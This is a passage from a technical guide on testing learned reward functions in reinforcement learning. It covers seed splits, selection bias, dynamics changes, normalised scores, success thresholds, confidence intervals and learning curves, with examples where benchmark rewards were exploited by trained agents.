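Held-out seeds are easy to generate in procedurally generated environments, where a program builds each level from a seed. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced the Procgen benchmark in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable but don't guarantee it, so even a perfect agent might fall slightly short of a full score.

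MiniGrid and BabyAI also build their grids from seeds. In BabyAI, a "level" is a type of task, such as going to a red ball, and each level has many seeds. In a very small grid, two seeds can produce the same layout, so it helps to compare the layouts as well as the seed numbers.

Experiments differ in how they split seeds between training and testing. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard Procgen protocol, which trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode or 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode, then draws test levels from the full range. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains each MiniGrid agent on a single environment and tests it on 1,000 unseen ones. *Beyond Specialization* (2026), a study of robot navigation, replaces its training maps every million steps, which gives the agent little opportunity to memorise them. It scores every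 policy on the same 1,000 maps per generator, so no policy gets an easier set than another.

The size of B has a large effect on generalisation. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each Procgen game and found strong overfitting to small sets in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. Because regularly repeating the whole comparison would take too much computation, they recommend a single training set of 500 levels, which is near the point where generalisation starts to appear. We should therefore expect an agent trained on 500 levels to score somewhat lower on new levels, whatever reward it was trained on.

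Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, repeated the exercise with generated levels of Super Mario Bros. They trained agents on three hand-written rewards and scored the agents on 1,000 held-out levels. All three rewards include points for progress and for finishing the level. The "runner" reward includes nothing else, the "killer" reward adds a bonus for defeating enemies, and the "collector" reward adds one for coins and power-ups.

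| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

The percentages count a level as won if any of ten attempts succeeds, so the chance of winning on a single attempt may be much lower. The number of levels beyond which more stop helping varies. From 10,000 to 50,000 levels, the runner plateaus, the collector keeps improving and the killer gets worse. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer lacked practice because each level came up less often in the same total number of training steps.

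The comparison across columns is more relevant to testing rewards. The agents in each row share their training levels, test levels, network and algorithm, so the differences come from the reward and the luck of training. At 50,000 levels, the agent rewarded for coins as well as progress had a win rate 20.7 percentage points higher than the agent rewarded only for progress. But the paper gives no win rates on the training levels, so the coin-rewarded agent may have learned to play better everywhere rather than to generalise better. The test levels also differ in kind from the training levels, because the researchers kept only test levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies.

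A small B also makes the downstream test less sensitive. If the control agent wins only 9% of held-out levels, a fresh agent can't do much worse, so a poor reward looks about as good as the true one. Collecting human comparisons on 10,000 levels is expensive, but A doesn't need to be as large as B. Researchers can learn the reward on a few hundred levels and train the agent on thousands of others, which gives the agent enough variety and tests the reward on new levels.

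Many of the environments described so far have no generator. Cobbe and colleagues argue that agents in Atari games keep meeting nearly identical states. To imitate this, they trained Procgen agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which an agent advances only by completing the current level. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. Shuffling the order of the levels showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

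Simulated control tasks vary even less. In Cartpole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, Cardenoso and Caarls describe starting values drawn between −0.05 and 0.05. The cart can travel 2.4 units either way before the episode ends, so its starting position varies by about 2% of that distance. A held-out environment seed therefore gives almost the same task. Success on such seeds shows that the policy tolerates small disturbances, but it is hardly evidence that the policy generalises.

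### Choosing the best of several rewards

Seeds can stop being held out without anyone training on them. Suppose a search produces eight candidate rewards, and the agents trained on them all have a true success rate of 0.5. The experimenter scores each agent on 20 episodes and reports the best. The standard deviation of each score is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/20}\approx0.112$, and the highest of eight independent, normally distributed scores lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean:

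$$0.5+1.42\times0.112\approx0.66.$$

The reported score is too high by 0.16, even though no agent has trained on the scoring seeds. About nine times in ten, the best of the eight candidates scores at least 0.60. The error grows with more candidates, and with 40 the expected best score is 0.74. Running more episodes reduces the error. With eight candidates and 100 episodes each, the expected best score is 0.57.

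The selected agent may have met easy episodes by chance, and its training run may have gone unusually well. Scoring the same agent on new environment seeds corrects only for the easy episodes. Correcting for both requires keeping only the reward from the search, training new agents on it with new training seeds, and scoring them on environment seeds that played no part in the selection. The same problem occurs in tests of language models, where held-out prompts take the place of seeds.

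Cardenoso and Caarls apply half of this remedy. During the search, their system LEARN-Opt and the version of Eureka they compare it with both train every agent with training seed 42. They ran each search ten times per task and trained five new agents on each resulting reward. One used seed 42 again, and they call its score peak performance. The other four used new seeds, and they call the average of their scores generalisation performance. They argue that someone who wants only a policy can rely on peak performance, but that only generalisation performance matters to someone who wants a reward.

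Despite its name, generalisation performance varies the training seed but keeps the environment's layout fixed. Each policy plays 128 episodes with random starting conditions, but the robot and the task are the same as in the search. The three sets are therefore close to A = B = C.

In a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, LEARN-Opt's ten rewards averaged 0.36 in peak performance and 0.15 in generalisation performance, measured as the share of time steps with the cabinet open. For the four-legged Ant, the average speeds were 6.27 and 5.30. Eureka's rewards did slightly better on the new seeds in both tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls say LEARN-Opt's rewards may have overfit the search seed. The evidence is weak because Ant speeds varied by about 2.4 from one search to another, but selecting rewards on a single seed would produce a drop in this direction.

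The LEARN-Opt paper also reports the best of the ten rewards, but again selects it by its score on the same four seeds used for the reported result. The best cabinet reward has a generalisation performance of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.35 between runs. If all ten rewards were equally good and their runs varied this much, picking the highest four-run average would inflate it by about 0.27. The simulator's own hand-written reward scored 0.36 without this selection. LEARN-Opt's best reward may still be better, but four more training runs on unused seeds would be a fairer test.

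In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) separated the reward search from the final test. In DERL, their system, a small language model combines simple signals into a reward formula. The signals include whether the agent completed the task and how sensible its early, middle and late steps were. DERL trains a policy on each formula using 80% of the training tasks and scores the policy on the other 20%. It then uses these scores to train the language model to write better formulas.

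One search shows how noisy such scores are. In one round of eight formulas, the language model wrote the same formula three times, and the three policies scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. Scores across the whole round ranged from 0.824 to 0.898, so the top formula could easily have beaten the other good ones by chance.

Cheng and colleagues therefore discard all policies from the search. They train a fresh policy on the full training set with the chosen reward and evaluate it on test tasks that the search never used. This takes little compute compared with the search, which requires 40 to 128 training runs in the basic version, DERL-base. The fresh policy adds one full-length run, or four when they repeat it with four training seeds.

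They test at three levels of difficulty in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation with six types of task. At L0, the policy trains on all six types and is tested on familiar kinds of objects in new positions or quantities. At L1, the objects and instructions are also new. At L2, the policy trains on four types of task and is tested on the other two. ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, has three similar levels. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four seeds.

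| Test | Task success only | Plain average of the signals | DERL-base | DERL-full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld L0 | 76.6 | 88.1 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld L1 | 71.1 | 85.4 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| ALFWorld L2 | 29.7 | 30.5 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ScienceWorld L0 | 21.1 | 37.9 | 47.7 | 98.2 |
| ScienceWorld L1 | 13.7 | 31.3 | 43.0 | 95.3 |
| ScienceWorld L2 | 10.9 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.3 |

Task success is the true reward here, so the policies trained only on it serve as control agents. In ALFWorld, the plain average beats them by 11.5 points at L0 and 14.3 at L1 but by only 0.8 at L2. Its weakness appeared on new types of task but not on new objects. The contrast is even sharper in ScienceWorld, where DERL-full, which switches to a new reward in each round of training, scores about twice as high as DERL-base at L0 and L1 but practically the same at L2.

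These policies start from a pretrained language model, so they are fresh only in that they inherit nothing from the search. The final policy also trains on the tasks that the search used, so A = B and C is separate. The L2 scores show that policies trained with DERL's rewards carry over to new types of task, but not whether the same rewards could train a policy on those types.

### Changing the dynamics or the layout

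New seeds change only what the generator varies, so the faulty reward in the maze example passed until the exit moved. A stronger test changes something that was constant throughout the reward's data, such as the position of a wall or the body of a robot, and then trains the new agent in the changed environment. This test usually keeps B and C the same and A separate, so the agent's own generalisation hardly matters.

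Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why rewards learned from demonstrations tend to fail this test. Demonstrations can't distinguish the true reward $r$ from a version with potential shaping,

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns any number to each state. Both have the same optimal policy. If the learned reward sees only the state and the action, however, it has to absorb the effect of the action, $s'=T(s,a)$, as it was in the original environment. When the dynamics $T$ change, the extra terms no longer match the agent's real movements.

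Suppose that at a junction with potential 5, turning left leads to a cell with potential 10 and turning right leads to one with potential 0. With $\gamma=1$, the shaping adds 5 for a left turn and subtracts 5 for a right turn. Over a whole route, these terms sum to the end potential minus the start potential, so they don't favour one route to the exit over another. If the two passages are swapped, correct shaping would subtract 5 for turning left, but the learned reward still adds 5. Each left turn then earns 10 too much, and the best policy may be to keep going the wrong way.

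Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled from a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They prove that, if the true reward depends only on the state and the states are sufficiently connected, a learned reward that also depends only on the state and is right under one set of dynamics is right under all. Their method, AIRL, splits what it learns into two networks:

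$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The network $h$ absorbs the shaping, and $g$ is the reward that they keep for training new agents.

They tested this in two changed environments. In a small maze, they moved the gap in the wall so that the agent had to go around on the other side. They also disabled and shrank two legs of the Ant robot, which then needed a different gait. Fu and colleagues report these true returns, averaged over five runs:

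| Method | Original ant | Ant with disabled legs | Maze with moved gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | 1,089.3 | 130.3 | −8.82 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | 1,238.6 | −41.4 | −31.2 |
| GAIL, old policy moved over unchanged | 1,358.7 | −58.8 | −29.9 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | 1,537.9 | 315.5 | −8.45 |

Apart from the bottom row, the scores for the original ant come from agents trained alongside the reward. On that robot, the version of AIRL whose reward also depends on actions scores higher than the state-only version. After the change, the action-dependent reward fails to make the ant move forward, while the state-only reward gets it to crawl on its two hind legs. Choosing by scores in the original environment would therefore have selected the reward that doesn't transfer.

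In the maze, the agent trained on the state-only reward scores within 0.37 of the control agent trained on the true reward, which supports the paper's description of its behaviour as near-optimal. On the damaged ant, it reaches only about 41% of the control agent's return. The state-only reward is clearly still useful for training there, but much less so than the true reward.

Later papers adopted this test. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same environments and trains new agents without any demonstrations from the changed version. Gleave and colleagues run the same kind of test in their PointMaze experiment by moving a wall. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, argue that requiring the reward to depend only on the state is too strict. Such a reward can't, for example, penalize a robot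 for the effort its actions take. Their method lets the reward depend on actions but first maps states and actions to a representation that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible. They tested it on four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics.

In the EvIL experiments, Sapora and colleagues tested a milder and a harder change to the environment. The milder one replaces 5% of the agent's actions with random ones. The harder one gives the robot limbs of different lengths and joints with different ranges, and they sampled ten such bodies for each type of robot. In both tests, agents trained on the learned rewards did better than policies that copied the expert's actions. The copied policies lost far more performance on the altered bodies than under random actions. Because the experiments used ten bodies, the result depends less on one lucky choice than it would in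 a test with a single moved wall or a single damaged robot.

The change must leave the goal intact, or the true reward will no longer represent what the designer wants. It should also resemble the differences expected when the reward is used. If the reward will only train agents on new levels from the same generator, poor results under altered physics are no reason to reject it, and a separate B drawn from that generator is the more relevant test.

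## Scoring on the true reward and setting a success threshold

After training the new agent, the experimenter needs a score for its performance and a threshold for success. Both depend on what the experimenter uses as the true reward. Benchmarks offer several candidates, which can rank the same two agents differently.

### What serves as the true reward

Most simulated benchmarks come with a dense reward, which is nonzero on nearly every step so that agents can learn from it. *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets 27 tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Its reward for walking multiplies three terms: upright posture, low effort, and forward speed up to 1 metre per second. Each term is at most 1, so a perfect episode of 1,000 steps has a return of 1,000.

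*Meta-World* (2019), which introduced 50 tasks for a robot arm, scores agents by a success flag rather than by reward, because the size of a reward doesn't directly show how successful a policy is. The flag is a yes-or-no test, usually of whether an object is close enough to its goal, and it still works when the dense reward changes. In *Meta-World+* (2025), McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues found that a new set of dense rewards had replaced Meta-World's original set without documentation. In the pick-and-place task, the highest reward per step fell from about 1,200 to 10, so a return that counted as a failure under the old rewards could be impossible to achieve under the new ones.

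Some experimenters measure a physical quantity, such as the distance a robot travels or how long it stays balanced. Such a measurement is easy to interpret but covers only one aspect of the task.

A success flag or a distance may also not show how the agent got its result, so experimenters use ratings to assess this. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid push a package to a target. Their system, RDA, writes reward code and revises it after a vision-language model has observed the trained agent. Early in the search, the agents succeeded every time according to the flag, but they leaned on the package with their torsos instead of pushing it as instructed. Their rating for following the instruction was 0.30 out of 1, and further revisions raised it to 0.68.

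Across four HumanoidBench tasks, RDA's average rating for following instructions was 0.70 and Eureka's was 0.47, but Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. Which system writes better rewards therefore depends on the choice of true reward. The instruction ratings came from a language model that watched videos, and they may favour RDA because it selects its rewards partly using a similar model.

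Returns don't always reflect differences in behavior that people notice. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) compared two methods for controlling a humanoid. The methods earned comparable returns on most tasks, but a large majority of human raters found one method's movements more natural. On a task with stairs, the method rated less natural earned the higher return.

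### The normalised score

A raw score says little without reference points. The normalised score places the fresh agent on a scale where an agent that acts at random scores 0 and the control agent scores 1:

$$\frac{G_R(\pi_{\text{fresh}})-G_R(\pi_{\text{random}})}{G_R(\pi_{\text{control}})-G_R(\pi_{\text{random}})}.$$

In the mazes with the moved exit, the fresh agent succeeded in 20% of episodes and the control agent in 96%. Suppose a random agent reaches the exit in 12%. The normalised score is then $(0.20-0.12)/(0.96-0.12)\approx0.10$. Dividing 0.20 by 0.96 would give 0.21, but more than half of that comes from successes that need no learning. Subtracting the normalised score from 1 gives the regret that the learned reward adds, as a share of the control agent's advantage over the random agent.

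The random agent matters most when random behaviour already earns a lot of reward. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that random behaviour earns about 273 on HumanoidBench's crawling task but only 2 on walking. The paper normalises returns so that random behaviour scores 0 and the benchmark's success threshold of 700, rather than a control agent's return, scores 1. A return of 350 therefore normalises to 0.18 for crawling and 0.50 for walking.

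Dividing an agent's return by the control agents' return is misleading when returns are negative. In the PointMaze results of Gleave and colleagues, the control agents averaged −5.19 and one set of failed agents averaged −27.3. The ratio is 5.3, which would make the failed agents look five times as good as the control agents.

The upper reference point needs as much care as the lower one. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn from fixed datasets, and gave a score of 1 to the average return in each dataset. On this scale, an agent trained on data from a mediocre policy can score 1 just by matching that policy's average return.

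A control agent trained only on a success flag may rarely receive any reward. On 12 tabletop tasks, Lee and colleagues report success rates of 17% for agents trained on the flag, 74% for agents trained on the benchmark's hand-written dense reward and 90% for agents trained on RDA's rewards. If random agents never succeed, the RDA-trained agents' normalised score is 5.3 with the flag-trained agents as the reference and 1.2 with the dense-reward agents as the reference. The higher score mostly reflects how hard it is to learn from a flag. It makes sense to score both the flag-trained and the dense-reward agents by the flag and to use the stronger group as the reference.

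Even then, the reference score can change with the version of the benchmark's reward. McLean and colleagues trained PaCo on ten Meta-World tasks at once, and its success rate was 26% with the original dense rewards and 74% with the ones that replaced them. An agent that succeeded half the time after training on a learned reward would score well above the first reference but well below the second.

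### Do benchmark scores match human judgement?

A normalised score is only as reliable as the true reward behind it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, includes a check on this. Its benchmark, BIRD, compares the reward-writing systems on 21 tasks from four suites. Each search ran for five rounds of eight candidate rewards, with one agent trained on each candidate. For every agent, the researchers recorded both the return under the suite's own dense reward and a separate benchmark score.

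They then showed 257 clips of trained agents to two raters, who rated on five-point scales how fully the agent completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares the completion ratings with each clip's score, both rescaled from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means the ratings and scores put the clips in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Suite | Score for each clip | Clips | Mean score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
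|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Success flag | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated robots) | Physical quantity, such as distance covered | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax (robots that care for a patient) | Share of steps with the tool on target and suitable contact force | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | Return under the shipped reward, divided by 700 | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

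On Meta-World the flag and the raters largely agree, which makes sense for tasks where anyone can see whether a drawer is open. The two low correlations have different causes. On Assistax the raters' judgments were more favorable than the scores, because the camera often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. The score is probably more trustworthy there. In one clip, a robot that did well on the shipped reward for scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. A force sensor detects such pressure much more reliably than a person watching a video.

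On HumanoidBench, the scores were generally higher than the raters' ratings. Nine of the 67 learned policies scored above 0.75, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The correlation of 0.26 is low partly because the raters put nearly every policy at the bottom of the scale, which left few differences in rank to compare. The difference between the mean score of 0.33 and the mean rating of 0.10 is more informative.

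Both raters were among the paper's authors. They didn't know which system had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study and were more familiar with these tasks than most people. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 on the 24 clips that both rated for completion, but only 0.54 on the 17 that both rated for naturalness. These ratings are weak evidence for small differences between agents, but the HumanoidBench result doesn't depend on small differences. Of the 73 naturalness ratings there, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters marked all 73 as high-confidence.

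### How the crawling reward pays for not crawling

The researchers used their two hand-scripted policies to check that the reward was at fault, not some oddity of training. One policy hops facing backwards when it should walk, and the other rocks in place when it should crawl. Both earned returns comparable to those of the high-scoring learned policies.

Sferrazza and colleagues give the crawling formula, which shows how this can happen. While the robot is inside the tunnel, each step pays

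$$0.1\times\text{low effort}+0.25\times\text{height}+0.25\times\text{orientation}+0.4\times\text{speed},$$

where each term is at most 1. A robot that holds a perfect crawling pose without moving collects up to 0.6 per step, or 600 per episode. That is 86% of the success line. To reach 700, it needs an average of only a quarter of the speed term. Since that term never goes below zero, rocking forward earns something and rocking back costs nothing.

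The walking reward multiplies its terms, so standing still earns very little. But the task description defines forward speed as speed along a fixed direction in the world, which would explain why a robot that faces the wrong way can still earn the reward.

To compare systems, BIRD scores crawling by average forward speed times the share of steps inside the tunnel. Rocking in place would score close to zero, but hopping backwards could still get a full score for walking. Each replacement score prevents only some exploits, so it is worth watching some high-scoring episodes whichever score the experimenter chooses. Otherwise, a learned reward can pass the downstream test by training agents to exploit the true reward.

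### Thresholds for episodes, agents and rewards

A success threshold can apply to an episode, an agent or a learned reward. Meta-World's success flag applies to a single episode. An agent might pass if it succeeds in at least 80% of held-out episodes, and a learned reward might pass if at least four of the five new agents trained on it pass.

Applying a success threshold to each episode instead of to the average return can change which agent passes. Sferrazza and colleagues mark success on most HumanoidBench walking tasks with a line at 700 on graphs of average return, and describe such lines as a qualitative indication. An agent that earns 1,000 in seven episodes of ten and falls over at once in the other three averages about 700, so it meets the line. An agent that never falls and earns 690 every time misses it. If each episode had to reach 700, the first agent would succeed 70% of the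 time and the second would never succeed.

Even with a yes-or-no success flag, the evaluator must choose when to check it. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) follows the original Meta-World rule, which counts an episode as a success if the object is close enough to the goal on at least one step. BIRD does the same. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) requires the condition to hold on the last step because that is closer to real use. An arm that sweeps a puck across the goal and off the table would succeed under the first rule but not the second.

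A fixed success threshold, such as a return of 700, makes results comparable between papers as long as nobody changes the reward. But it doesn't adjust for difficulty, so a task may be impossible to pass with a given learning algorithm. Setting the threshold at a share of the control agent's normalised score, such as 0.9, accounts for difficulty, but a poor control agent then lowers the threshold. If the control agent barely beats random behaviour, small chance differences also produce huge changes in the normalised score.

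The success threshold can also be the co-trained agent's score on the true reward. McKinney and colleagues use this threshold when they ask whether fresh agents do at least as well as their co-trained counterparts. It directly tests whether the frozen reward can reproduce what the learning process achieved. But if the co-trained agent explored too little and learned nothing, a useless fresh agent passes. In HalfCheetah, longer training improved the co-trained agents, so the threshold rises with their training budget, and two rewards for the same task can be held to different thresholds.

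An invented example shows how much the choice of threshold matters. We train five new agents on each of two learned rewards, P and Q, in the mazes with randomly placed exits, and score each agent by its success rate in percent.

| Reward | Five fresh agents | Mean | Median | Agents at 70% or more | Agents at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 74, 75, 75, 77, 79 | 76 | 75 | 5 | 0 |
| Q | 15, 31, 93, 95, 96 | 66 | 93 | 3 | 3 |

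With a threshold of 70%, five agents trained on P succeed, compared with three trained on Q. At 90%, the three trained on Q still succeed, but none trained on P do. P has the higher mean score, although Q has the higher median. Training on P reliably produces mediocre agents, whereas training on Q can produce excellent ones but often doesn't. Someone who can train several agents and weed out the failures by watching them would therefore choose Q, while someone who has to use the first agent they train would choose P.

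### How many episodes a threshold needs

An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 episodes seems to meet a threshold of 80%, but ten episodes say little about its true success rate. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ over $n$ independent episodes, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

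with $z\approx1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 8 successes in 10, the centre works out at 0.72 and the half-width at 0.23, so the interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the intervals for every possible result of ten trials. Five successes give 0.24 to 0.76, which overlaps widely with the interval for eight.

The more familiar formula, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would give 0.55 to 1.05 here, although a success rate can't exceed 1. For ten successes in ten episodes, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the agent can never fail. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for this reason. The Wilson interval for ten out of ten is 0.72 to 1, so even ten successes in ten episodes can't establish a success rate above 80%.

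*RoboLab* (2026), a robot benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) arrives at about the same number, because 100 episodes reduce the half-width of the 95% confidence interval to ten percentage points even in the worst case. With 80 successes in 100 episodes, the interval is 0.71 to 0.87.

The number needed to clear a threshold depends on how close the agent is to it. The whole interval lies above a threshold $t$ when the observed rate is above $t$ and

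$$n>\frac{z^2\,t(1-t)}{(\hat p-t)^2}.$$

Showing that an agent exceeds an 80% threshold takes about 62 episodes if its observed success rate is 90%, and about 246 if it is 85%. An agent whose true rate is 90% will score below 90% in roughly half of all tests, so it would often fail a 62-episode test. With about 110 episodes, it would pass four times in five. A threshold close to the expected score therefore requires many episodes, and 100 are too few to reliably separate 80% from 85%.

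*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that detecting a 20-point difference under conventional standards requires 57 matched pairs when the fresh agent and the control agent play in the same environment instances.

All these numbers describe one trained agent. *Training Hybrid Quantum Policies with Classical Surrogates for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the training run, not the episode, as the unit of analysis, which is also the right unit for judging a learned reward. Even if all five agents newly trained on a reward pass, the Wilson interval for the share of such agents that would pass is 0.57 to 1.

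### Strong learners and saturated tasks

A threshold separates rewards only if some pass and others fail, so it can't separate them on a saturated task, where every reward reaches the top score. BIRD trained its Meta-World and MuJoCo agents with PPO, a standard algorithm, at its default settings for a million steps. BIRD describes this set-up as deliberately modest, because a stronger learner solves several of the ten Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward. Even with PPO, the published systems had saturated six of the ten, and every system reached the maximum on a MuJoCo pole-balancing task.

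A learned reward can also fail the test because the learner is too weak. When Sferrazza and colleagues released HumanoidBench, they trained agents on the benchmark's own rewards for about 48 hours per run, and the agents stayed below the success threshold on most tasks. A year later, *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) solved a range of these tasks in under three hours on a single graphics processor. The same learned reward could therefore have failed the test in 2024 and passed it in 2025 with the same threshold. BIRD uses FastTD3 for its HumanoidBench agents.

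A modest learner exposes differences in how well rewards guide an agent, but it is less likely to discover behaviour that exploits a flaw in the reward. Seo and colleagues found that a reward tuned for PPO produced a natural walk when PPO trained on it, while FastTD3 learned a gait with abrupt arm movements that made it unfit for a real robot. Testing only with PPO would have missed this problem, and the researchers warn that return may not show it either. If resources allow, evaluators can use a modest learner to rank the rewards and a strong one to search the best of them for loopholes.

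Another response is to drop saturated tasks, as Omi and colleagues did with datasets that every method solved. This makes differences between methods easier to see, but the choice of tasks can change which method wins. When they drew random subsets of 10 from their 57 continuous-control datasets, about 25% of the subsets had a different winner from the full set. With subsets of 20, about 15% did. Their study compares learning algorithms, but a comparison of rewards can have the same problem. It is safer to drop tasks before testing any learned reward, for example those where agents trained on a deliberately crude reward already match the control agents.

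### Setting the threshold in advance

An experimenter who has seen the scores of P and Q can make either one win by choosing a threshold of 70% or 90%, both of which sound reasonable. Experimenters should therefore fix the threshold, the rule for a successful episode, and the number of episodes and agents before scoring any fresh agent. If the reward has an intended use, that use should determine the threshold. Otherwise, a share of the control agent's normalised score is easier to defend than a round number. Experimenters who set a threshold after scoring can at least disclose this in the paper. *Training Hybrid Quantum Policies with Classical Surrogates for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* labels its two thresholds as descriptive and does not claim to have registered them beforehand.

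Fixing the threshold prevents this kind of selection, but a single pass rate still hides most of the information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends a performance profile. It counts how many of the scores are at or above a threshold $t$, divides by the total number of scores, and repeats this for every possible $t$:

$$S(t)=\frac{\text{number of scores at or above }t}{\text{number of scores}}.$$

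For the invented rewards, P is ahead at every whole-number threshold from 16% to 75%, and Q is ahead from 76% to 96%. A reader with a different use in mind can look up the threshold that suits it.

The profile also shows how far the failing agents fall short, which a pass count ignores. Omi and colleagues report a single number with a similar purpose, the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from a threshold, counting scores above it as zero. With the threshold at 90%, P's gap is 14 percentage points and Q's is 26.8, so P does better on this measure even though none of its agents pass. With only five agents per reward, the simplest option is to print all five scores.

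## Comparing learning curves

The scores discussed so far are measured at a single point, usually the end of training. A learning curve shows how the score changes during training. Two curves are worth plotting for each new agent: its average return on the learned reward, which it is trained to increase, and its average return on the true reward, which it never receives.

To measure both the learned and true returns, the experimenter pauses training at regular intervals, runs the current policy for a set of episodes, and sums each reward separately over those episodes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* does this at up to 20 evenly spaced checkpoints per run. Because the learned reward is frozen, learned returns can be compared across checkpoints. If the reward were trained alongside the agent, a rise in learned return could come from a change in the reward.

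The horizontal axis should show steps rather than episodes, because episodes can differ greatly in length. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of one agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that finds the goal in 100. The first agent may look like the faster learner in the second episode, but it has had about 100 times as much experience.

### Reading the two curves together

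If the fresh agent's learned return and true return both rise, the learned reward is guiding it towards the task, at least for this amount of training. The control agent's curve shows how much higher the true return could go. If the fresh agent's true return levels off well below the control agent's while its learned return keeps climbing, it is getting better at something the designer doesn't value.

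If the agent's return doesn't rise under either the learned or the true reward, the agent has learned nothing, and the test gives little evidence about the best policy under the learned reward. The control agent's curve shows whether the task is too hard for this set-up.

If the learned return rises while the true return falls, training works but the reward favours the wrong behaviour. However, the true return can't fall far if it starts near its minimum. In the mazes with the moved exit, a random agent succeeds in 12% of episodes, so even a terrible reward can lower that curve by only 12 points. A true return that stays flat while the learned return rises is therefore also reason to suspect the reward.

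The true return can also rise and then fall while the learned return keeps rising, so the learned curve alone can look like steady progress. In the earlier maze, the exit is in the top-right corner, but the network gives a reward of 1.2 per step at the end of an unexplored passage. A new agent may first learn to go to the corner, for a learned return of 90.5 and a true return of 1. If it later explores the passage, it can raise its learned return to 106.95 while its true return drops to 0.

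For the Atari agents that exploited frozen rewards, the learned return also rose while the game score collapsed. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* plots only one seed for each of the three games, so its plots don't show how often this happens. The paper also reports temporary drops in the game scores of co-trained agents, especially when some of the preference labels were wrong.

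Averaging over agents can make a sudden collapse look gradual. Suppose five agents all succeed every time until they discover a loophole, one at 200,000 steps, the next at 400,000, and so on up to a million. Each agent's success rate drops suddenly from 1 to 0, but the average falls by only 0.2 at a time. Plotting each run separately shows the sudden drops.

### Four ways to summarise a curve

Comparing many rewards usually requires a single number per curve. There are four common choices:

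- **Final score:** the score at the end of training, often averaged over the last 10% of the curve to reduce noise.
- **Peak score:** the highest score at any checkpoint.
- **Area under the curve:** the average height of the curve over the whole of training.
- **Steps to threshold:** the amount of training before the score first reaches a chosen level.

They can disagree when the curves cross. The invented example below shows the true success rates, in percent, of agents trained on two learned rewards, J and K.

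| Training steps | 0 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10 | 60 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| K | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 85 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives these summaries, with steps to threshold counted at checkpoints:

| Summary | J | K | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 60% | 85% | K |
| Peak score | 90% | 85% | J |
| Area under the curve | 67% | 49.5% | J |
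| Steps to 80% | 400,000 | 800,000 | J |

The area also depends on when the experimenter stops training. If both agents trained for another million steps and stayed at their final levels, the areas would be 63.5% for J and 67.25% for K, so K would rank higher.

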